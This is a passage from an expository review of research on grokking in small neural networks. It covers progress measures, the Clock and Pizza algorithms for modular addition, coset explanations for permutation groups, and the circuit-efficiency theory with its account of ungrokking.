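The best evidence for this account is that the accuracy the network would have if it kept only its key frequencies rises well before its actual accuracy does. A good part of the circuit was therefore already in place, but something else in the output was masking it. Weight decay then removes the memorizing weights, since the circuit fits the training pairs just as well with smaller weights. The circuit isn't quite complete before the jump in accuracy, though, because the restricted loss (the loss using only the key frequencies) continues to fall during cleanup and bends as the jump begins. The measures don't separate how much the improving circuit and the fading interference each contribute to the jump.

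The same order appeared in the four networks with other starting weights. All five networks finished memorizing by around epoch 1,400, but the jump came at a different time in each. A network trained without weight decay never generalized, and its excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the circuit did not form.

### The hindsight objection

Restricted and excluded loss depend on the five key frequencies, which vary with the starting weights and cannot be known until training ends. To calculate the restricted loss at epoch 3,000, the researchers must therefore use the frequencies they found at epoch 40,000. The measure is bound to end low, because the finished network answers correctly with those frequencies alone. It also ignores any frequency that grew for a while and then died out, so the final circuit may seem to have developed more directly than it did. Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026),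 in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, extend this criticism to reverse engineering in general. They write that researchers identify the final solution from a network that has already been trained, which makes it hard to test competing explanations of the delay in generalization.

Nanda and colleagues also acknowledge that the analysis took a great deal of manual work and that the measures apply only to small networks on one algorithmic task. They add that they have no general notion of a critical point that would let them predict when the jump will come. Plotting the restricted loss up to epoch 5,000 would have shown that the circuit was growing, but not whether the jump was 1,000 or 10,000 epochs away.

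However, choosing the measures in hindsight determines only where their curves end, not the order in which they change. If the network had assembled the circuit all at once, the restricted loss would have dropped together with the loss on unseen pairs, and the excluded loss would have stayed low until then. That result was possible, but the measures instead changed gradually over thousands of epochs. The run without weight decay also shows that the excluded loss doesn't rise in every network that trains for long enough.

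The dependence on known frequencies is also easy to remove. In a footnote, Nanda and colleagues suggest calculating the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the highest value, and they report broadly similar curves. This version can be calculated during training, because it requires knowing only that the solution will consist of waves. The Gini coefficient and the sum of squared weights don't need the frequencies either, but the Gini coefficient changes mostly during cleanup, when the jump is already under way.

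The measures support the claim that the jump was the visible end of a gradual process. Looking back is legitimate for explaining the jump, but the measures would not warn of one in advance. Nanda and colleagues suggest that circuits found in small models could guide the search for measures in larger ones, or that researchers might discover measures that work on any task. They say they are cautiously optimistic.

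### Measures that need no key frequencies

In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) looked for measures that would also work for other operations modulo 97, including subtraction, multiplication and polynomials such as ab + b. They proposed two, both calculated from the Fourier transform of a weight matrix.

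Fourier frequency density is the fraction of cosine and sine components that are more than half as large as the largest component of the same kind. Modulo 97 there are 48 frequencies, so a network with five strong ones, each with a sine and a cosine, would score 10/96, or about 0.1. Fourier coefficient ratio is the smaller of the cosine and sine components at each frequency divided by the larger, averaged over all frequencies. It is low when each frequency appears mostly as a cosine or mostly as a sine.

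Density falls as a network groks addition, but it is of little use for multiplication, where the trained network uses all frequencies about equally. The ratio falls instead, because the multiplication network favours cosines. The spread across frequencies probably comes from the order of the numbers. Multiplication adds exponents, and a wave along the exponents spreads over all frequencies when the numbers are in their usual order. For ab + b, both patterns appear. Some polynomials that cannot be factored showed no clear pattern, and the networks failed to grok them. Furuta and colleagues therefore widened the range of tasks, but a researcher must already know what kind of representation an operation produces to choose between the two measures.

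In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) used the inverse participation ratio, a measure from physics, to examine single neurons. They applied a Fourier transform to the weights that connect a neuron to the 97 possible values of an input, then divided the sum of the fourth powers of the components by the square of the sum of their squares. The result is 1 if only one component is nonzero and 1/97 if all components are equal. They averaged this ratio over the neuron's weights for a, for b and for the output. In a network with one hidden layer, the average over all neurons rose steadily throughout training, while accuracy on unseen pairs jumped late.

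These researchers also tested whether the measure distinguishes neurons that memorize from neurons that generalize. They trained a network on half of the addition table after replacing 35% of the training answers with random ones. Without regularization, the network learned the false answers and still reached nearly 100% accuracy on unseen pairs. Its neurons fell into two groups, one with high and one with low ratios. When the researchers deleted neurons starting with the lowest ratios, the network stopped giving the false answers but kept its accuracy on unseen pairs. When they started with the highest, accuracy on unseen pairs fell first and the network still gave the false answers. This is stronger evidence than a measure that rises at the right time in training, because the researchers predicted from the ratio alone which ability each deletion would remove.

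The experiment also complicates the three-stage account. If a network can answer unseen pairs almost perfectly while it still holds well over a thousand memorized false answers, it doesn't have to clear out memorized material before it can generalize. With regularization, Doshi and colleagues saw the network generalize first and drop the false answers afterwards, at which point its training accuracy fell to the share of true answers. Nanda and colleagues' network could discard its memorized answers without losing accuracy because the circuit produced the same ones, whereas a circuit that adds correctly doesn't produce the false answers. The two studies also used different activation functions and losses. Still, the result favours the view that the balance between circuit and interference determines when accuracy jumps, and that removing the memorizing weights is one way to shift that balance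 towards the circuit.

### Features that improve while the loss stands still

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, ask whether a network can keep learning while its training loss is flat but clearly above zero. In the run of Nanda and colleagues, the training loss was near zero after memorization, so the network could change a good deal while the loss stayed flat. At a loss of around 1.5, it is less obvious that the network could learn more without the loss changing.

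They use two measures. One is the Fourier fraction, the share of the hidden neurons' total variance over all p² pairs that comes from the part of their values that depends only on a + b modulo p. To isolate this part, they average each neuron's values over all pairs with the same sum modulo p and subtract the neuron's overall average. The Fourier fraction requires no choice of frequencies, and it can be well below 1 in a good network. When the neurons square their inputs, it is only 2/5 in the network with the largest possible margin on the full table, because squaring a sum of two waves also produces waves in a − b, 2a and 2b.

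The refitted read-out tests whether the hidden neurons already contain enough information to answer unseen pairs. At a given point in training, the researchers freeze the neurons, fit new output weights to the training pairs by least squares with a penalty on large weights, and score the result on the held-out pairs. They never put the new weights into the network, so training is unaffected. The measure requires no assumptions about waves or angles, so it could also be applied to tasks that nobody has reverse-engineered.

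The main experiment used networks with one hidden layer of 512 neurons, trained on 80% of the table modulo 31 (768 pairs), with the other 193 pairs held out. Each update moves the weights by a fixed distance, however small the gradient is, so they keep moving even when the loss is flat. The researchers used development runs to choose the settings and a window of training, updates 4,500 to 12,000, and fixed both before drawing the starting weights and data for the 20 main runs.

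In all 20 runs, the network classified every training pair correctly throughout the window, and the training loss varied by 6.3 to 7.8%. Held-out accuracy rose from zero to between 91.7 and 98.4%, and the Fourier fraction rose from about 0.02 to about 0.12. The refitted read-out reached 90% accuracy by update 6,500 in every run, while the network's own output weights reached it between updates 9,631 and 11,665. The hidden neurons could therefore support 90% accuracy at least 3,000 updates before the network achieved it, so the refitted read-out gives an advance signal without requiring knowledge of the final circuit.

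The signal doesn't carry over to every network. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained ten networks with one hidden layer at each of five primes and scored them on a joint criterion of the timing of the rise, the final accuracy, the growth of the Fourier fraction and a perfect training fit. Nine passed at p = 23, four at 31, and none at 47, 61 or 101. With three to five hidden layers, 117 of 120 networks passed at p = 31. In one- and two-block transformers, the design closest to that of Nanda and colleagues, the refitted read-out lagged behind the network in all 30 runs when held-out accuracy passed 50%. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's proofs start from specially constructed weights, and they haven't shown that ordinary random weights lead to such weights. In one of these proofs, the refitted read-out is accurate from the first update and the network only at the end.

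Mallinar and colleagues, cited by Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, use a related measure in both shallow neural networks and kernel machines. It tracks how closely a learned matrix approaches a circulant pattern, in which each row is a shifted copy of the one above.

### Computing the destination before training

Jeong, Kim and Hwang address their own criticism by using only the task to calculate the state a network should reach. They study groups in general, and most of their experiments use S5, the group of 120 permutations of five objects.

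Representation theory, the branch of mathematics that describes groups by matrices, splits the space of possible embeddings into blocks, much as Fourier analysis splits a list into frequencies. A standard formula uses the group's multiplication table to compute a projector for each block, a matrix that extracts the part of an embedding in that block. The researchers prove that a subspace respects the symmetry of the task only if it consists of whole blocks. They call a subspace of whole blocks "right" if those blocks together distinguish all the elements of the group, which is not always the case. For the permutations, the smallest right subspaces have 16 of the 120 dimensions, and there are only two of them.

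When Jeong and colleagues confined a network's embeddings to this subspace from the start, the median time to generalization fell from 64,050 steps to 150. Turning the starting weights toward a random subspace of the same size did not help. They also removed the right subspace by confining the embeddings to blocks that do not distinguish all the permutations. Counting in the multiplication table gives the best accuracy any network can then reach. In one case they predicted 149 correct answers among 8,640 test pairs, and all ten networks got 149. They note that this result confirms the counting but doesn't show that the delay is a search.

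The measure for undisturbed training is alignment, the share of the embedding's squared size that lies in the right subspace. It starts at about 0.13, the value expected by chance for 16 dimensions out of 120. In 20 ordinary runs, it rose long before accuracy on unseen pairs did and ended at a median of 0.905. When the researchers paused runs at step 5,000 and rotated the embeddings toward the right subspace, which increased alignment, the networks generalized about twice as early on all five seeds.

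Jeong and colleagues also tried to predict when the jump would happen. Before collecting data, they wrote down five possible formulas relating the starting alignment s to the step at which a network generalizes. As they had expected, the best fit was t₀ + C/s^r. They fitted its three constants only to runs that had begun with a head start, and it predicted a median of 63,158 steps for the ordinary runs, against an observed 64,050. The other four formulas were off by at least 29%.

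This goes a good way toward answering the hindsight objection, though less for modular addition than for permutations. Modulo a prime p, any one frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 is enough to distinguish all the numbers, so the method ranks them equally. For p = 113, it gives 56 tied two-dimensional subspaces, each spanned by a sine and a cosine, and doesn't predict which of them a network will use. It does predict that the network will use waves, as Nanda and colleagues had already found, and there is now a proof that symmetry permits only subspaces built from whole frequencies. Even for permutations, networks used the same one of the two tied candidates in all 20 runs, and the researchers don't know why.

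The formula also does not predict when a given network will generalize. Ordinary runs all start near the same alignment, so the formula predicts nearly the same step for all of them, but the 20 runs generalized anywhere between steps 27,600 and 160,500. Its constants come from networks already trained to the end, and the exponent r was 3.2 with one set of random seeds and 4.4 with another. Alignment also does not measure how long a network has left before it generalizes. Its median at generalization was 0.545, but eight of the 20 networks ended training with alignment between 0.33 and 0.58 and still generalized fully. When the researchers pushed alignment below its chance value, the network recovered the lost alignment within 1,400 steps and generalized no later.

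## How later studies corrected the algorithm

Restricted and excluded loss are calculated from the finished circuit of one network, so the three-stage account applies to other networks only if they learn a similar algorithm. Networks that store numbers as waves can still add them in different ways. Zhong and colleagues described a second way, which they named the Pizza algorithm. They called the original the Clock algorithm, because adding hours on a clock face also means adding angles.

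### Averaging points instead of adding angles

Both algorithms start with a and b as points on a circle. The Clock adds their angles, which gives another point on the circle. The Pizza only averages the two points, which gives the midpoint of the straight line between them:

midpoint = cos(w_k(a − b)/2) × (cos(w_k(a + b)/2), sin(w_k(a + b)/2)).

The first factor depends only on a − b and sets the midpoint's distance from the centre. The second depends only on a + b and sets the direction, which is reversed when the first factor is negative. All pairs with the same sum modulo p therefore have their midpoints on one line through the centre.

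Modulo 7, the sums 1 + 1, 0 + 2, 4 + 5 and 3 + 6 all equal 2. At frequency 1, the midpoints for 1 + 1 and 0 + 2 lie at 51.4 degrees, at distances of 1 and 0.62 from the centre. Those for 4 + 5 and 3 + 6 lie in the opposite direction, at 231.4 degrees, at distances of 0.90 and 0.22. All four midpoints are therefore on one line through the centre. The points closer to this line than to any other answer's line form two opposite slices, which is why the algorithm is called the Pizza.

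The network has to double the midpoint's angle to get the answer. Twice 51.4 degrees is 102.9, and twice 231.4 is 462.9, one full turn past 102.9, so both halves of the line end up at the angle that stands for 2. The network can approximate this doubling with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. The two agree at every multiple of 45 degrees and differ by at most 0.17 in between. Two neurons that set negative inputs to zero can together produce |x|, one by passing on x when x is positive and the other by passing on −x when x is negative.

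The table compares the two algorithms step by step.

| Step | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Represent a and b | Points on a circle | Points on a circle |
| Combine them | Add the angles | Average the points |
| Nonlinear operation needed | Multiplication | Absolute value |
| Score of candidate c | cos(w_k(a + b − c)) | The same, times the midpoint's distance from the centre |

The extra factor in the last row lowers the Pizza's score for the right answer on some pairs. The Clock always gives the right answer a score of 1, whereas the Pizza gives it 1 for 1 + 1 but only 0.22 for 3 + 6. Modulo 59, the modulus in these experiments, the factor falls to 0.027 for pairs on nearly opposite sides of the circle. A network has to rely on its other frequencies for those pairs, since numbers that are nearly opposite at one frequency are usually not at another.

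### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with one whose attention weights they had fixed at a constant. They used two measures.

Gradient symmetricity compares how a score responds to small changes in the embedding of a and in the embedding of b. The Pizza starts by adding the embeddings, so a change in either has the same effect and the measure is 1. In the Clock, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the value of the other. The measure was 0.99 for the network with constant attention and 0.33 for the ordinary one.

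Distance irrelevance is the spread of the right answer's score among input pairs with the same a − b, divided by the spread among all pairs. It is low if the difference between the inputs accounts for most of the variation, as the Pizza algorithm's extra factor implies. It was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the ordinary one.

The researchers also edited the networks so that only one circle remained in the embedding. The network with constant attention then got every pair wrong at certain values of a − b, while the ordinary network's accuracy did not depend on a − b. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the edited constant-attention network's scores, and the Clock formula explained 75%. The Pizza algorithm predicts which pairs should fail, so this result is better evidence for it than a fit to the scores of an unedited network.

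To see what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues mixed each network's learned attention weights with constant ones in varying proportions. At a width of 128, the size used by Nanda and colleagues, networks switched from Pizza to Clock as the learned share grew. Wider networks switched at a larger learned share. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width makes the neurons more capable but helps attention less, since an attention weight remains a single number. At a width of 1,024 they found, after several tries, a network with fully learned attention that was a Pizza by both measures. They also think some networks near the switch use the Clock at some frequencies and the Pizza at others.

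### What the hidden neurons do

The formula with absolute values shows that neurons can double an angle. It doesn't explain how the hundreds of neurons in a trained network do it. Yip and colleagues found the answer in the phases, the sideways shifts of the waves. In their constant-attention transformers, trained modulo 59, most neurons respond mainly to one key frequency, and the input of neuron i is proportional to

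cos(w_k(a − b)/2) × cos(w_k(a + b)/2 + φ_i),

where φ_i is the neuron's phase. The weight from the neuron to the score of candidate c is proportional to cos(w_k c + 2φ_i). The output phase is thus twice the input phase, and the phases of the neurons at one frequency are spread fairly evenly around the circle.

The doubled phase matters because of what a neuron does to a wave. Setting the negative half of a cosine to zero leaves a shape that is no longer a pure wave. It contains a constant, the original wave, a wave of twice the frequency and some smaller, faster ones. In the sum over all neurons, the output weights line up the double-frequency parts so that they add, while the other parts arrive with evenly spread phases and cancel. With infinitely many evenly spread neurons, the sum becomes an integral:

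∫ ReLU[cos(w_k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(w_k c + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w_k(a + b − c)),

taken over a full turn of φ, where ReLU[x] is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The right-hand side is the wave that the output needs. If the midpoint lies on the opposite side of the centre, the cosine inside the brackets changes sign. This is the same as shifting φ by half a turn, which shifts 2φ by a whole turn, so the result does not change.

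A real layer has a limited number of neurons, so it approximates the area under a curve with rectangles, one per neuron. A neuron's phase sets the height of its rectangle, and the size of its weights sets the width. In the network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely, 512 neurons covered four key frequencies, and the approximation error over all inputs was 3 to 5%.

Yip and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the error from the weights alone, without running the inputs. The limit was between 48 and 70%, depending on the frequency. Any limit below 100% shows that the explanation captures something real about the layer, but these limits are more than ten times the actual error. They attribute the gap to their incomplete understanding of how the network spaces its rectangles. In 100 of 151 networks with different random seeds, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input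 and output. In these networks, the actual error was below 10% for 82% of the frequency groups.

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same doubled and evenly spread phases in a simpler network, with one hidden layer and no attention, trained on the full addition table modulo 23. They describe the cancellation as a majority vote among noisy neurons.

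The neurons also explain why the Clock formula fitted the scores of these Pizza networks so well. In about 84% of neurons across the seeds, the second-largest wave has twice the frequency of the largest. These second waves add a term to the scores proportional to −cos(w_k(a − b)) cos(w_k(a + b − c)). When a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, cos(w_k(a − b)) is close to −1, so the term raises the right answer's score where the Pizza is weak. The total score then depends much less on a − b, as in a Clock. Zhong and colleagues had seen similar extra circles in the embedding, but their finished network kept 99.7% accuracy without them.

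### Matrices or cosets

For groups other than modular addition, too, a good fit to the scores had not settled how networks compute the answer. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda) proposed that they multiply matrices, while *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* argued that they use cosets. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) examined networks with one hidden layer trained on the 120 permutations of five objects and found a structure that both earlier studies had overlooked.

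Each permutation has a 4 × 4 matrix, and multiplying two of these matrices matches carrying out their permutations in a row. The matrices act on five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space, and each matrix shuffles the vectors just as its permutation shuffles the five objects. Wu and colleagues found that each neuron corresponds to an ordered pair of the vectors, and that its input weight for a permutation depends only on where the permutation moves one vector of the pair. The weight therefore takes at most five values across the 120 permutations, one for each block of 24, and these blocks are cosets. Researchers could therefore find either matrices or cosets in the same weights, depending on which they looked for.

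To score a candidate answer z for the permutations x and y, the network in effect undoes x and y and checks what remains of z. If z is right, the remainder is the permutation that leaves everything in place. If z is wrong, the remainder moves some of the five vectors onto others, and the neurons for those pairs lower the candidate's score. The network never multiplies the matrices of x and y, consistent with the coset study's finding that no layer did.

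Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by turning them into proofs. They wrote a program that takes a network's weights and an explanation of them, and calculates a minimum accuracy that the network is certain to reach over all 14,400 pairs of permutations. If the explanation is wrong, the minimum is still correct but useless, such as 0%. With their own explanation, the program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks and ran three times faster than trying every pair. With the earlier explanations alone, they couldn't get a useful guarantee faster than by trying every pair.

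This is better evidence than the earlier fits and ablations. It doesn't prove that those accounts can't support a guarantee, since an attempted proof may fail because its author missed a shortcut. For more than half the networks, the new explanation did not yield the 95% guarantee either.

### One algorithm at a higher level

Cosets cannot explain addition modulo 113. Because 113 is prime, the numbers modulo 113 contain no smaller group except 0 on its own, so they cannot be sorted into blocks of more than one number. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) proposes a looser notion, the approximate coset, and argues that it covers both the Clock and the Pizza.

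An approximate coset is a run of numbers that are neighbours on the circle of one frequency. Modulo 7 and at frequency 1, the neighbours of 2 are 1 and 3. At frequency 2, the numbers go around the circle in steps of 4, because 2 × 4 is 1 modulo 7, so the neighbours of 2 are 5 and 6. For the problem 5 + 4, frequency 1 narrows the answer to 1, 2 or 3, and frequency 2 narrows it to 5, 2 or 6. The answer is 2, the only number in both runs.

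McCracken and colleagues compare this to the Chinese remainder theorem. The remainders after division by 7 and 13 determine any whole number from 0 to 90. If they are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. Each remainder narrows the number down to an exact coset, and the two cosets share one member. The networks use approximate cosets instead and find the shared member by adding up scores.

The researchers trained transformers and networks without attention, with one to four layers, on many moduli. In the first layer of every design, the input to nearly every neuron was the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b with the same frequency. Replacing the neurons with fitted waves did not lower accuracy across a wide range of training settings. They also proved that a neuron of this form is active only on an approximate coset.

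Results modulo 66, which has exact cosets, only partly support the comparison. Networks of all designs were more likely to learn the frequencies that produce exact cosets. But they often learned just one such frequency alongside others that produce none, and the researchers saw no meaningful difference between the neurons for the two kinds of frequency.

The proposal works as a common description partly because its requirements are weak. It fits any network with single-frequency neurons and a few frequencies that agree only on the right answer. It does not cover how a network turns waves in a and b into waves in a + b, which is the step where the Clock and the Pizza differ.

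Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that networks do not learn the Clock in practice. They took a Clock network and a Pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues and looked at the inputs to all the neurons of one frequency together. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the points filled a disc, as the midpoints of pairs of points on a circle do. If the networks had already added the angles, the points would have lain on a circle. Hundreds of new networks gave the same result, with very similar distributions of phases for constant and learned attention. In both designs the neurons were also most active when a was close to b, a pattern Zhong and colleagues had treated as a mark of the Pizza.

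They also prove that the Clock's circle cannot appear at this point if every neuron receives a wave in a plus a wave in b. That assumption already excludes waves in a + b, so the proof adds little and the case depends on the measurements.

These measurements make it hard to maintain that the two kinds of network work in entirely different ways, but the differences that Zhong and colleagues found in the scores and in the effects of removing circles remain. A single network can also mix the two methods. The original network of Nanda and colleagues multiplied waves in its attention heads at two key frequencies, like a Clock, and left the other three to the neurons, like a Pizza. The Clock's multiplication therefore does seem to occur in at least some trained networks. All five researchers who wrote the approximate coset paper also worked on the follow-up, so it isn't an independent check of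 their proposal.

### Circles, few frequencies and interference

Waves are the best-supported part of the original account, though not every network stores them as clean circles. Zhong and colleagues found circular embeddings in only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached full accuracy, and in 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers. Other embeddings formed lines or looping curves in three dimensions, which the study did not explain. Its test for circularity was strict, however. The main directions of the embedding had to be almost pure waves, so a direction that mixed two frequencies would fail. McCracken and colleagues looked at neurons instead of embeddings and found waves nearly everywhere.

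The small number of frequencies depends on the design. Most of the networks of Yip and colleagues had three to five. McCracken and colleagues found that a network with a single hidden layer and one-hot inputs uses all the available frequencies, and that adding a trainable embedding or a second layer reduces the number to a handful. They don't know why. They did prove that a handful is enough. Suppose a network uses m random frequencies with equal weights, and the right answer's lead should exceed a share δ of its score. This happens with a probability of at least ρ if

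m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

where n is the modulus. For an even chance of a lead of more than a tenth, four frequencies are enough modulo 113, and eight are enough for a modulus a hundred times larger. In the trained networks, too, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

Interference between frequencies matters more than the original account suggested. In the Pizza algorithm, adding several waves widens the right answer's lead and also corrects the answers for input pairs that a single frequency gets wrong. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in their Pizza network, accuracy fell to 32.8%.

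The products can come from attention, the neurons or both, so the algorithm is not one fixed sequence of steps. The claim to have fully reverse-engineered it was also too strong, since even the later account of the neurons by Yip and colleagues covers only the case of constant attention and gives loose guarantees.

The progress measures are less affected, because they depend on the frequencies in the scores, not on how the network combines a and b. In a Pizza network, keeping only the waves in a + b would replace the factor |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| in the scores with its average over all pairs, about 0.64. The restricted loss should therefore fall as either circuit forms, so it cannot be used to tell which one a network is building.

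## Competition between a memorizing and a generalizing circuit

One explanation of late generalization applies to both Clock and Pizza networks. A network can fit its training pairs by storing the answers or by computing the sum, and weight decay favours whichever solution gets the same scores from smaller weights. Nanda and colleagues speculated in an appendix that the complexity of a memorizing solution grows with the number of training pairs while that of a generalizing solution stays constant, so the two must cross at some number of pairs. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) made this idea precise enough to test.

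### Efficiency

Their theory starts from two opposing pressures in training. Once a network answers every training pair correctly, scaling up all its scores still lowers the loss, which pushes the weights to grow, while weight decay pushes them to shrink. Training can settle only where the two pressures balance.

When two circuits both answer the training pairs correctly, their scores add up, and the loss on those pairs depends only on the total. The size of the weights depends on which circuit supplies it. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large scores from small weights. To compare two circuits, they imagine both scaled to the same average score, and the one with the smaller norm is the more efficient. (The plain ratio of score to norm would not work as a definition, because it changes as a circuit grows. In a network with three layers, doubling every weight multiplies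 the scores by eight.)

Suppose the memorizing circuit needs a norm of 40 to give the right answers a certain lead over the wrong ones, and the generalizing circuit needs 20. Weight decay acts much like a penalty on the squared norm, which is 1,600 for the memorizing circuit and 400 for the generalizing one. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by strengthening the generalizing circuit and weakening the memorizing one, without changing the scores on the training pairs. As this happens, the answers on unseen pairs go from wrong to right.

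Varma and colleagues add that efficiency produces a delay only if the network learns the generalizing circuit more slowly than the memorizing one. They checked these conditions in a simulation that used two fixed look-up tables in place of a neural network's circuits. One table held the right answer for every pair, while the other was right on the training pairs and confidently wrong elsewhere. Gradient descent adjusted only the strength of each table, and a table whose strength started low gained strength slowly.

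| Norm of generalizing table | Norm of memorizing table | Starting values (generalizing, memorizing) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.005 and 1 | Grokking |
| 4 | 2 | 0.005 and 1 | Loss on unseen pairs stays high |
| 1 | 2 | 1 and 1 | Generalization without delay |

The simulation confirms that the conditions are sufficient, but it gives little evidence about whether real networks meet them. Varma and colleagues also calculated the best division of strength between circuits that give identical scores on the training pairs. The division depends on κ, which corresponds to the number of weight layers in a circuit. If κ is 2 or more, the most efficient circuit should get all the strength. If κ is below 2, a circuit with norm P should get strength proportional to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)). The simulation used κ = 1.2, which makes the exponent −3, so a memorizing table with twice the norm of the generalizing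 circuit gets one eighth as much strength.

### The critical dataset size

The generalizing circuit should be more efficient because it computes the sum. When a new pair is added to the training set, it already gives the right answer and can stay as it is, whereas the memorizing circuit needs extra weight to store the new answer. The generalizing circuit should therefore be equally efficient for any amount of data, while the memorizing circuit becomes less efficient as the data grow.

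With only a handful of pairs, memorizing is presumably more efficient. The two circuits are equally efficient at some larger number of pairs, called the critical dataset size. A network trained on far more pairs than this should grok, while one trained on far fewer should keep memorizing however long it trains. The theory also implies that the strength of weight decay affects how long the switch takes but not the critical size, which depends only on the circuits' relative efficiency.

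To measure efficiency, Varma and colleagues needed networks that contained only one kind of circuit. They trained one-layer transformers of the same design as those of Nanda and colleagues, again modulo 113. For memorizing networks, they replaced the training answers with random ones, which left no rule to find. For generalizing networks, they trained on large parts of the addition table and kept only the networks in which waves of the form cos(w_k(a + b − c)) made up more than 95% of the size of the scores. This check relies on the reverse-engineered circuit.

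Varma and colleagues then varied the number of pairs, the strength of weight decay and the random seed. Memorizing networks needed a larger norm to reach a given score when they had more pairs to store, while the norm that generalizing networks needed did not depend on the number of pairs. But the norms varied widely between seeds, and the most efficient memorizing networks needed a smaller norm than the generalizing ones. They suggest that different starting weights lead to different key frequencies, some of which require a larger norm than others.

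### Networks that lose their generalization

The theory predicts that grokking can reverse. If a network that has generalized continues training on fewer pairs than the critical size, the memorizing circuit becomes more efficient than the generalizing one, and weight decay should shift the network back toward memorizing. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking.

In one experiment, networks were trained on the full addition table until they answered every pair correctly, then trained further on only a small subset. Over a narrow range of subset sizes, final accuracy on the removed pairs fell from very high to nearly zero. Networks left with around 800 to 1,000 pairs, or 6 to 8% of the table, ended at roughly 70%. The strength of weight decay barely changed the accuracy at each subset size, as the theory predicts. This loss of accuracy, called ungrokking, also occurred on nine other tasks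 with modular arithmetic and permutations, and on most of them the strength of weight decay again made no difference.

Neural networks often lose an old skill when they train on new material, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. In ungrokking, the researchers only removed training examples, and the network already answered all the remaining ones correctly. It is hard to see why it would unlearn addition unless something other than accuracy favoured memorizing. Varma and colleagues also predicted ungrokking before they observed it, which makes it the best evidence for their theory.

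Near the critical size, the theory allows training to end with either one circuit or a mixture that generalizes only partly, which the researchers call semi-grokking. They trained 200 networks from random weights, ten at each of 20 sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. At least six clearly ended with partial generalization, one at 83% accuracy. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before they generalized fully. In one run with 1,532 pairs, accuracy on unseen pairs rose to about 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million, and then rose to 100% as the norm of the weights suddenly dropped.

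Semi-grokking is weaker evidence than ungrokking. It is rare, the theory did not require it, and Varma and colleagues guess that many of the partly generalized networks would have generalized fully with more training. The formula for the best division of strength also fits it poorly, since even a network with one hidden layer has two layers of weights, and the formula allows no mixture for κ = 2. The researchers speculate that the long plateaus may instead reflect a series of generalizing circuits, each more efficient and slower to learn than the last.

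The result of training also depends on the starting weights, which a single critical size does not account for. A network trained from random weights reached about 70% accuracy with roughly 2,000 pairs, whereas the ungrokked networks reached it with less than half as many. If efficiency alone determined where training ends, these numbers would agree. Networks that started from a generalizing solution also finished with a lower training loss than networks that started from random weights, so training from random weights had not found the best solution available. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical size is "an oversimplified concept".

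Slow training can be mistaken for a failure to generalize. Nanda and colleagues trained some networks on 20% of the table, and these had not generalized after 40,000 epochs. They may only have been slow, since they had about 2,550 training pairs, more than any network in the experiment on semi-grokking. The same may be true of the networks modulo 53, which had 843 training pairs and generalized only under stronger weight decay. Nanda and colleagues suspect that memorizing so few pairs takes little weight, so only strong decay favors the generalizing solution. According to Varma and colleagues, stronger decay should speed up the switch from memorizing to generalizing but not decide whether it happens.

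### Competing neurons in the parity task

The competition is easier to see on sparse parities, which a few neurons can compute. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, trained networks with 1,000 hidden neurons to find the product of three hidden bits in a string of 40, using 1,000 examples and weight decay. At each point in training, they removed neurons one at a time, starting with those with the smallest input weights, to find the smallest group that still gave the same predictions as the whole network.

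This group of neurons shrank by orders of magnitude when accuracy on unseen strings jumped. In five runs, it ended with 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons. Merrill and colleagues proved that eight neurons can compute the parity of three bits by matching each of the eight possible combinations, and that another design needs only six. They speculate that their networks learn variants of these two designs. A four-neuron solution also exists, but none of the networks learned it.

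The final group of neurons had about the same average norm as the rest until shortly before the jump, then grew rapidly while the others decayed. They could reproduce the network's answers on their own only after the jump. Among individual neurons, those that dominated during memorization grew slightly and then died out, while those in the final group were inactive at first. Total weight can therefore fall while the weights that matter grow. Merrill and colleagues believe that this growth caused the jump, but they did not test this by restricting the growth.

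They also found that the early solution is not always pure memorization. On modular division, a two-layer transformer scored close to zero on unseen pairs before it grokked. On addition, it scored well above chance, and its accuracy matched the share of unseen pairs (a, b) whose mirror image (b, a) was in the training set. The network had apparently learned that the order of the two numbers doesn't matter. The true addition table therefore requires less memorization than random answers, which have no such symmetry. Varma and colleagues trained their memorizing networks on random answers, so those networks probably give too high an estimate of what memorizing addition requires.

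### Fixing the length of the vectors

If memorization relies on large weights and large values inside the network, an architecture that prevents both might skip it. Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, tested this on a small transformer trained on 30% of the addition table modulo 113. The network rescaled each internal vector to length 1 before and after every step, so only the vector's direction could carry information. This puts the vectors on a sphere whose dimension is set by the network's width, not on the circles of the Fourier algorithm. The network also limited its output scores to between −10 and 10, so it could not keep lowering its loss by scaling them up.

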